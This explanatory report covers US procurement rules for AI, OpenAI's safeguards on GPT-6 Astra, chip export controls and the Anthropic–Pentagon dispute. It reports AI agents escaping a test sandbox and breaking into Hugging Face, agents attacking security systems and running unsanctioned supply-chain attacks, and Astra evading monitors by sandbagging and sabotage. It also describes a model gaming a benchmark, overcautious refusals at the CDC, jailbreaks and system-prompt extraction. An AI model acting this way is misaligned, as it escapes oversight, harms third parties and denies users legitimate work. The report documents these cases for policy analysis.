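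An agency and its contractor could also agree to revise the licence paragraph for an individual order, but not the neutrality terms. A large developer might have got the "any lawful purpose" wording removed this way, but a small reseller would have had much less chance.

In June, GSA removed both March terms, the licence and the ban on refusals. Crowell & Moring describes the replacement as a licence limited to the work defined in the contract or order and to the model's commercially available features. If the commercial product refuses certain requests, it seems the government's version would too. Legal 500 describes the final version only as a licence to use the model, and FedScoop's account of the final text mentions neither March term. The clause still overrides a contractor's conflicting terms of service.

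### Foreign components, open models and suppliers

The March ban on foreign components would have been extremely hard to obey, because developers everywhere build on software written in many countries. It covered any AI component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled, including open-source parts of a model. Under the final clause, MeriTalk reports, contractors must as far as possible choose systems that people in the United States build and run, with safeguards against control by a foreign government. They must also disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. A developer that adjusts a model to comply with European law might therefore have to disclose the change.

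The rules for open models depend on how much a developer publishes. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, a "fully open model" has publicly available architecture, parameters, code and datasets. An "open-weight model" has public parameters, but its training code and data are private. Contractors don't have to pass down the foreign-control terms for fully open models. This exception doesn't cover open-weight models, which include most of the best-known downloadable models because few companies publish their training data.

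This may matter less than it appears to. Nvidia had complained that the June draft would impose duties on publishers of open models who never receive government data and could not comply, which would in effect exclude their models from federal contracts. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," wrote Bruce Andrews, its chief external affairs officer. GSA largely accepted the point. Duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data, and a company that posts weights for others to download receives none. The prime contractor, which contracts directly with the government, must still meet the preference for American systems.

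Resellers had a related complaint about the March draft. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company selling a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to vouch for its AI supplier's compliance with every provision, even though it bought access under standard online terms it could not negotiate. The final clause asks contractors to use "best efforts" to check suppliers, and they can use suppliers' written attestations and existing security certifications as evidence. But Legal 500 warns that a contractor may still depend on the developer for information the contractor has to report, such as a change to the model.

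### What the final clause requires

The government can run automated tests of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content", and for anything else it chooses. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, supports testing for bias but told Will that she does not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with the company that produced it.

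The government's right to test a model matters more because it can also suspend the model. FedScoop reports that the June draft let the government suspend a model until the contractor had dealt with performance problems, whereas the final clause allows suspension "at any time". An agency apparently does not have to show a breach first. If the agency terminates the contract for cause, the contractor may owe the costs of removing the model, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. The March draft had no cap and did not require the government to warn the contractor and give it time to fix the problem.

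Contractors must also provide "commercially reasonable means" for human oversight, intervention and traceability. If a model searches several databases and drafts a recommendation on a benefits claim, for example, its operator must make a summary of the recorded steps available so that an official can see which sources the system consulted. MeriTalk notes that the requirement does not include explaining the model's internal reasoning. An official could therefore discover that the system used the wrong file, but would find it harder to learn why it gave one document more weight than another.

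Several deadlines apply when something goes wrong or changes:

- a material violation of the clause: 72 hours after the contractor actually knows of it;
- a security incident that may affect government data: 72 hours after discovery at most, followed by daily updates;
- a material change that significantly increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful: seven days;
- a planned change such as adding or replacing a model: 30 days in advance;
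- a developer's decision to retire a model: five business days after the developer gives notice.

Because the 72-hour deadline applies only once a contractor "actually knows" of a violation, a contractor that never looks for violations may never trigger it. The seven-day notice is probably more useful for tracking a model's behaviour, because developers adjust their models frequently, and without a notice an agency might be using a noticeably different system from the one it tested.

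### Do the terms reach other customers?

Government purchasing has changed ordinary products before. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard for low power use, and power-saving features became normal in computers sold to everyone. The features were cheap to include and few customers objected, so manufacturers had little reason to make separate computers for the government.

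Whether a change made for a government buyer reaches other customers depends largely on where the developer makes it. A developer will rarely repeat initial training for one buyer, so a change made at that stage will probably reach every customer. If an agency only wants drier answers on political topics, the contractor can write a system prompt for that agency and leave the commercial product alone. Post-training is somewhere in between, since a developer can make a special version for an important customer but would then have to test and maintain both. Anthropic made such versions in 2025 with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies that it said would refuse less often when working with classified material.

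The GSA clause favours separate versions in some respects. Contractors must keep government data apart from other customers' data and generally store it on approved services. If an agency pays for a customised model, the contractor must reserve that version for the government and could not sell it to a bank, for example. Unless told otherwise, the contractor must also delete the model's fine-tuned weights when the contract ends. It could keep what Mondaq (2026) describes as "general capability gains", which are improvements that do not incorporate, derive from or reveal government data, and these could eventually benefit other customers.

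Other terms make developers more likely to give government and commercial customers the same product. An agency that buys a standard commercial model gets what the developer offers everyone else. A neutrality duty that covers how contractors "design" and "train" a model applies to more than its settings, so it could affect the version other customers use. A developer that must give federal contractors 30 days' notice of a replacement model might also find it simpler to notify all its customers.

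The buyer's size also matters, but few reliable figures show what share of AI developers' sales comes from government. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1, so immediate revenue can't have been the motive. They presumably wanted later sales, and perhaps the reputation that comes with government use. A company hoping for these benefits may accept terms that the current payments wouldn't justify.

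A company can also decide that the terms are too burdensome. Will reports that companies warned GSA they might have to pursue government business outside its contracts. BSA, a software industry group, asked GSA to apply the clause to companies that deliver LLM services only if they build and run custom systems for the government, arguing that the others would probably be unable to comply. That would exempt most commercial products from the federal terms. GSA did not go that far, but the final clause is narrow, and its neutrality duty is mild enough that many contractors could probably meet it with prompts, testing and records. Nobody appears to have measured whether Executive Order 14319 has changed the answers that nongovernment customers receive.

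### Can buyers check what vendors tell them?

Agencies rely on vendors for much of what they know about a model. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how much vendors disclose in the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and independent evaluation. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, created the form, and more than 300 public organisations use it.

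The researchers analysed 39 completed forms. Two reviewers independently scored the answers from 1 (minimal disclosure) to 3 (substantive disclosure), using a published rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, then settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score on this. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images" and no indication of what the images showed. Performance reporting was no better. Twenty-one forms contained no results, and 18 of those referred to a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which is hard to interpret without knowing the questions. None of the reported evaluations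 used a public dataset, so a city could not easily compare two products or repeat a vendor's test.

The interviews suggest why vendors gave weak answers. The coalition publishes many of the completed forms in a searchable registry, and several vendors treated them as advertising. They also worried that competitors would find any details in the registry or get them through a public records request. One called the company's methods "our edge". Others had built their products on another company's model and could not describe training data they had never seen. The coalition was poorly placed to catch weak answers because its review mostly checked whether vendors had filled in the form.

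These results measure how much vendors disclosed. The researchers did not check whether the answers were true, so the study is not evidence that vendors lied. The sample is small, and eight of the nine vendor interviewees worked for companies with 50 or fewer people. A frontier developer has far more staff to write documentation and usually publishes some test results anyway.

Unlike these local governments, GSA can demand documents under a contract, test the model itself and suspend it. Confidentiality might persuade vendors to disclose more than they would on a public form, although the June draft expressly let them withhold source code, weights and trade secrets. Borrowed models are a harder problem. A company reselling a frontier model to a federal agency may know no more about its training than a company selling to a city, and an attestation from the developer is still a self-report.

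Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using such forms to start a conversation with the vendor, then adding independent audits, pilot projects or direct tests. Tests could show how a model answers politically sensitive questions and whether small changes in wording change the answers. They would reveal much less about what the developer did in training, and agency staff would need the time and expertise to rerun them whenever the model changed.

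## How does technical architecture govern a model and its users?

A purchasing clause binds only the companies that sign it, but a developer's design choices apply to everyone who uses the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and restricted it in almost every way a developer can. The company trained Astra to refuse certain requests, added separate systems to monitor its work, kept its parameters private and reserved its strongest hacking features for selected users.

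### Why OpenAI restricted Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and requires stronger safeguards above them. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits of every severity for them, all without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal. In September OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model at this level.

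Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench was weaker evidence than it looked. The benchmark tests whether a model can build exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

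Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* offers some outside support for OpenAI's claim of a large jump in ability. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave Astra tasks against current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra improved substantially on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither it nor the comparison model solved any in the top "Elite" category. These results can't settle whether Astra belongs above the Critical line, because OpenAI drew that line and made the judgement itself. OpenAI also decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough for release.

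### Post-training

OpenAI publishes its intentions in the Model Spec and must then train a model to follow them. For users under 18, the Spec sets general principles, which OpenAI's safety policies turn into stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and dangerous challenges. OpenAI post-trains Astra to apply those limits when a user is known or predicted to be a minor. It then tests the model on difficult examples from real use.

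As long as OpenAI keeps the weights private, only OpenAI can change this layer, and doing so requires more training. Users can try to get around the layer with a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat a model's refusals. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. The prompts were deliberately hard, so these rates do not describe ordinary use.

But an attacker can keep trying. As an illustration, if attempts were independent, which real ones are not, a model that refused 91.5% of them would refuse ten in a row only about 41% of the time (0.915 to the power of ten). OpenAI has a stricter test that counts a model as successful only if it withstands every attempt the attacker makes. Astra also beat earlier models on this test.

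Post-training also has to stop a model from doing harm that nobody requested, and the evidence on whether it does so conflicts. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra extremely hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that across 54,218 simulated tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol 73, although Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials.

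On 28 September the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Supply-chain attacks target software that other programs depend on.

Both sets of results could be right. Astra may have learned to avoid the kind of shortcut in OpenAI's test without learning to respect boundaries in general. OpenAI updated the system card on 9 September to acknowledge that finding no failures in its tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

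### System prompts

The provider, the user and any business that builds on the model can each change their own instructions in minutes, which makes those instructions hard to audit.

Neumann and colleagues argue that governing through system prompts assumes that the text shows what its writers intend and that the model will behave accordingly. To test these assumptions against the research, they sorted the claims in their set of 287 papers from 2022 to 2025 by eight goals, such as stability, security and auditability. They found supporting and critical claims for every goal. On stability, for example, some papers reported that ranking instructions by priority kept behaviour consistent. Others found that models sometimes followed a lower-ranked instruction more reliably than a higher-ranked one, or lost track of instructions in long conversations.

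The researchers found only eight policy documents that deal explicitly with system prompts, and they studied the American and European approaches in detail.

The American case is Executive Order 14319, the order on "unbiased" models, which lets a vendor show ideological neutrality by disclosing its system prompt, among other documents. The OMB guidance of December 2025 requires vendors to supply at least a model card, system card or data card, but these usually leave out the system prompt. Agencies may ask for more under four headings: training, evaluations, controls added for an organisation, and changes by third parties. System prompts appear under all of these except evaluations. An agency could therefore read an instruction to be neutral and accept it as evidence without checking the answers. (GSA's later clause, with its right to test models, partly fills this gap.)

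The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that helps providers comply with the AI Act. Under the code, providers of advanced models that present systemic risk should supply a specification containing the model's principles, their order of priority, the topics the model should refuse and the system prompt. Evaluation teams receive this document so they can compare the instructions with the model's behavior. But the code doesn't cover instructions that other businesses add. It also doesn't require a version history, or a new evaluation when the prompt changes, so a disclosure can go out of date within days.

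Neumann and colleagues warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a vendor can satisfy a disclosure rule with a carefully drafted prompt even if the model ignores half of it. They recommend testing all the layers of instructions together, recording each change and setting pass marks before release.

Disclosing a system prompt may also help attackers find weak points. Most foundation model providers keep their prompts confidential for this reason and for commercial ones. However, several of the reviewed papers report that outsiders can extract hidden prompts at high rates, so secrecy may keep the text from honest auditors without stopping attackers from getting it.

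The review compares claims from other papers, many of them about older models. Astra was 99.99% robust on OpenAI's tests of whether users can override higher-priority instructions, which suggests that this weakness has shrunk considerably. But a model can stop every user from overriding an instruction to "be objective" and still give slanted answers, because it is much harder to specify what objectivity means than which instructions take priority.

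### Classifiers and monitors

Refusals can fail, so OpenAI also runs classifiers outside the main model. Some check the text of a conversation, while others check the numerical activity inside the model for signs of cyber abuse. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, OpenAI monitors a wider range of activity and Astra refuses more kinds of requests. OpenAI controls all of these measures and can adjust a classifier without retraining Astra.

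Separate monitors check the written reasoning and actions of Astra itself for misbehaviour whenever it uses software tools, and can halt a task automatically. Someone using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may then be able to review the action and continue. For a business that connects to Astra through its own software, the task simply stops. OpenAI warns that the monitors can halt work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity, especially if an agent has been running for a long time.

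Attackers also target classifiers. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, even against the best-defended systems.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes another weakness of the monitors. Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI stresses that it had instructed the model to hide in most of these cases. Still, monitors that depend on reading a model's reasoning will become less useful if models keep getting better at controlling what they write.

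### Tiered access

Since August 2026, OpenAI's Daybreak programme for vetted defenders has had two tiers. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, Daybreak Blue offers general models adapted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models specially trained to find flaws and test exploits.

OpenAI's figures, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, show how much a user's status can matter. The ordinary version of Sol complied with 1.5% of a set of defenders' requests. Blue access raised this to 2.0%, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model available through Red, complied with 95.0%. TechRadar could not verify these numbers. If they are right, approval for Blue made almost no difference to these requests, and the important decision was who got access to Red.

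OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced cyber features from the first testers to Daybreak Blue. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Daybreak organisations received the general model first, and that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were due to get it within days. In November OpenAI added *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a version trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope a researcher sets.

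Tiered access can keep the strongest features from unapproved users, but it can't stop approved users from misusing those features. It can also exclude people with an urgent and legitimate need. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said in ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* that Hugging Face's staff had been unable to use frontier models while responding to the July attack. He thought Daybreak Blue would fix this.

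The developer can change which requests its model refuses at any time. GPT-5.5-Cyber complied with 57.3% of the defenders' requests, and OpenAI raised that to 95.0% in the next version after security researchers complained about refusals. OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to make this change, though it may well have been sensible.

### Releasing or withholding the weights

OpenAI has kept Astra's weights private and encrypts its checkpoints, the saved copies of the model's parameters. If OpenAI published the weights, users could run Astra without its classifiers and access tiers.

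Withholding one model limits access to its abilities only temporarily if other developers publish similar models. AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the newer gap held for Astra, open-weight models would catch up with it between January and April 2027. That estimate extrapolates from two models, and a later open-weight model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading American closed models. Still, access controls on Astra seem more likely to give defenders a head start than to keep its abilities restricted permanently.

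A developer that wants to publish weights can try leaving dangerous material out of the training data. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models in October 2026. The filtering worked and left other abilities largely intact, but someone may be able to restore the missing ability by fine-tuning the model.

Capable agents also make it harder to withhold specialised models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, asked agents to rebuild biological AI models from published papers. A version of Astra without its biological refusals reached 83% of the original models' performance, compared with 69% for Sol. Scientists could keep a biological model's weights private and still publish enough for an agent to build a fairly good copy.

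### Controls on chips

Chip controls make it harder for a foreign rival to train or run a model comparable to Astra, but they don't change how Astra answers anyone. Governments can impose them without the rival's cooperation. The US government does this mostly by requiring export licences, which the Commerce Department grants or refuses.

An administration can loosen chip export controls quickly. By January 2026 the Trump administration had said it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, with 25% going to the US government. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that a House committee then voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict exports by statute, despite opposition from David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. The bill would also have let Congress block individual licences.

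Lawmakers tried to attach that bill and two others to the annual defence bill. Citing people familiar with the negotiations, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had cleared all three for the final text by 4 December. None was yet law. A separate Commerce rule was already in force, Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

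| Measure | What it does or would do | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department rule | Requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and some other countries | In force since 19 November |
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; restricts remote use through overseas data centres | Cleared for the defence bill |
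| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Match Act | Directs US officials to negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment for China, then apply American controls abroad | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the Commerce Department license remote access to covered chips when it poses a serious security risk | Passed by the House |

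The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the three attached bills had a good chance of passing with it. But a similar measure was left out of the previous year's version after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

The Chip Security Act is the closest of these to architecture in Lessig's sense, since it would put part of the enforcement in or around the chip. Timing a chip's replies to a trusted server is one way to check its location. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Nvidia and others in an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which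 can track processors for government audits.

Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that three people were charged with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. The bill would also make manufacturers report credible information about diverted chips. But a location check can't identify who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent a processor that stays in Malaysia, and the remote-access provisions and the November rule try to close that gap.

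### When containment failed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face and other services. OpenAI took days to discover this, according to Engadget. Sol and an unreleased model powered the agents, and OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

OpenAI tested its safeguards after the incident and believes the ones it used for customers at the time would have prevented it. Even if that is true, evaluators often switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do. A dangerous model may therefore have the fewest restrictions before release, when outsiders know least about it.

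AISI, a government evaluator, had similar trouble when it ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

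OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It added stricter isolation, monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a job, and alignment tests that an Astra model must pass before employees can use it. These safeguards are sensible, but OpenAI chose them and can relax them later.

### Should private engineers make these rules?

Suppose a security researcher wants Astra to write an exploit for a flaw in her own company's software, to prove that the flaw is serious. OpenAI's policy determines whether the model may help, and OpenAI's staff decide whether she qualifies for Daybreak, but a classifier may still stop her. No legislature voted on these controls. If a government agency refused her a licence, she could normally demand reasons and appeal, but a private company owes her little beyond its own terms of service.

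OpenAI also has a financial interest in the decision. Fortune reports that the company regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. An official who sold products to licence applicants would face questions about conflicts of interest, though OpenAI's interest doesn't show that it chooses its trusted users badly. The rules also reach well beyond American customers. Neumann and colleagues point out that a provider may apply one jurisdiction's constraints everywhere because separate versions are harder to run.

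Defenders of private rule-making reply that somebody has to choose the rules. When a user asks for an exploit, the model can help, refuse or help only certain people, and each of these is a rule. Lessig made the same point about university networks. Even an instruction as bland as "be helpful" requires the developer to decide what counts as help and for whom. On this view, private rule-making should be judged by whether outsiders can see and challenge the choices.

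The claim that design choices are unavoidable is convincing. OpenAI has disclosed many of its choices. Anyone can read the Model Spec and point out where Astra departs from it, and the system card includes unflattering results. OpenAI has disclosed much less about the classifiers' boundaries or how staff judge Daybreak applicants. Some of that secrecy is reasonable, since attackers would study the details.

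People can read and criticize the Model Spec, but OpenAI decides whether to change anything. A law could require developers to announce changes to their rules, give reasons when they refuse access, and let an outside body hear appeals. Developers could do all of this without publishing details that would help an attacker.

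## What happens when a buyer rejects a model's built-in limits?

OpenAI decides what Astra refuses, and most customers have to accept its decision. The US military is a big enough customer to challenge a developer's limits. In early 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove two limits on how it could use the company's model, Claude. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes. One court has since struck down the first designation, and another has upheld the second.

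The most detailed public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* that Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026.

### The contract and the two refused uses

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the department moved to Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, in March 2025. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than those for commercial customers and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a human decision.

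These limits don't seem to have worried the department at first. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

That autumn the two sides began discussing GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. Officials told Anthropic that it must drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to add an "any lawful use" term to every contract for AI services, including those with other companies.

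Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Improvements in models could remove the first objection but would probably strengthen the second, because better models are better at surveillance and a promise to use Claude only lawfully doesn't help much if the law is out of date.

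### The ultimatum and the two designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because Claude would have to be both too dangerous to buy and essential to the government.

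Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Defense Department and similar users six months to phase it out. Several agencies acted on the post the same day, although it was not an executive order.

Hegseth then posted his own directive, ordering the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barring every military contractor, supplier and partner from any commercial activity with the company. Read literally, the ban would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this ban.

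On 4 March Anthropic received two formal notices, one under each statute. The same morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the department, emailed Amodei contract language and said they were "very close". Two days earlier Michael had signed the memo describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security.

Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March. In California, it sued over the two posts and the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, lets an excluded supplier challenge its exclusion directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days.

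The first rulings already pointed in different directions. Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of the military's AI supply during an active conflict. (The United States had gone to war with Iran around the time of the designations.)

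### Were the limits in the contract or in the model?

Anthropic limits the commercial version of Claude through training and safeguards, much as OpenAI does with Astra. It also limits that version through a usage policy that customers must accept. Claude Gov's only monitoring safeguard records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

The two limits that the department rejected were in the usage policy and were not, strictly speaking, built into the model. Lin found that this policy was purely contractual for the department's work, because Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how officials used the model. If an officer had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, Anthropic might have had a claim for breach of contract, but it probably would never have found out.

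According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the D.C. Circuit majority thought training could constrain military operations even though Anthropic had no access to a model after delivering it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The department could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude would fail when needed.

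According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on two incidents. In one, Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency. In the other, Anthropic claimed that a possible military operation would break its terms.

Both incidents look less serious in Lin's account. The first appears to be a 2025 problem with refusals by the commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the government to fix it, and Lin saw no sign that the CDC thought the refusals malicious or even careless. In the second, an unnamed Anthropic executive talking to a software vendor questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Anthropic did nothing to stop the operation, and before the designations Amodei told the department that the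 company had no objection.

The CDC incident is good evidence that trained refusals can obstruct a legitimate government user, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic would train its contract terms into Claude Gov, which it had built to refuse less. Still, any developer could train its contract terms into a model, and a buyer would have trouble confirming that it hadn't.

The department originally made a more dramatic claim, with Michael warning in his memo of 2 March that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that this was impossible. A deployed Claude model is static, and Anthropic cannot access it. To change anything, the company has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it. Michael repeated the warning in a court declaration on 17 March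 but dropped it from his next one a week later. The government's lawyers eventually said that real-time access was not the department's true concern, and argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future model.

Lin thought the testing answered this argument as well, because the department decides when to deploy a new model and offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate. This criticism is fair, but the department could have made a better case. Passing every test doesn't settle the matter for either Claude or Astra, because a model might still refuse an unusual request in combat. That is a reason for caution about using *any* language model in a weapon, though, and Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

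### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law that Congress passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can use it | The defence secretary | Executive agencies generally |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Kind of risk | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, unwanted functions, data extraction or other manipulation of covered products or the information on them |
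| Main safeguards | Consultation, a written finding that less intrusive measures won't work, and an explanation to Congress | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, and no less intrusive measure available |
| First court to hear a challenge | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Lin struck down the designation on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two to one on 25 September |

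Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert attacks. The 2010 Senate report discussed counterfeit and malicious code, and the department's 2012 instructions mentioned foreign intelligence services and terrorists. Unlike a saboteur, Anthropic had stated its terms openly and offered to help the department move to another supplier. Lin did not think that asking awkward questions or insisting on a contract term made a supplier an adversary.

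The D.C. Circuit majority did not dispute this reading of § 3252. Steptoe reports that it also accepted Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but the majority held that § 4713 doesn't require one. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports, from Anthropic's later petition, that the majority took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so the question was what Anthropic did, not why. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

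Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought § 4713 required the same malicious intent as § 3252, because Congress had wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She did not think Congress had in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

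Henderson seems to have the better argument about the text. "Any person" covers more people than "adversary", but the phrase doesn't define manipulation. Lawyers often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it, and this list begins with sabotage. If manipulating a model means only arranging or controlling it, every developer manipulates every model it trains. The majority's test would then depend almost entirely on whether an agency reasonably feared the consequences, and judges rarely second-guess the military about that.

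### Did the department follow the required steps?

Lin found several procedural failures. Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. He sent identical notices to six congressional committees without the explanation that § 3252 requires. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it instead on the first business day after Hegseth announced the result.

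The judge also held that the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to reply before the government cut it off from federal work. She reasoned that the department had misunderstood how Claude works and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if officials had asked.

The D.C. Circuit was far more forgiving of the department. According to Mondaq, the majority agreed that the department had not followed § 4713's advance-notice procedures but called this harmless error. Anthropic's petition quotes the majority as saying that earlier process "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. The majority also found that the department had adequately shown that it had no less restrictive option. It rejected the due process claim because the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then let the company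 contest them.

"Promptly" is debatable, because Anthropic (2026) states in its D.C. Circuit brief that it received the notice on 4 March but not the underlying determination until 19 March, after it had sued.

The harmless error finding is harder to accept. If an official's determination to act makes a hearing pointless, officials owe less process the more determined they are. In August the D.C. Circuit had itself ruled on a similar question, in a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese technology company that the department had labelled a "Chinese military company". It held that the government should have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond before applying the label, and it refused to presume that a response would have made no difference. Lin relied on that ruling. It is odd that a Chinese company was entitled to more advance process than an American one, although the government claimed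 particular urgency in Anthropic's case.

### Free speech

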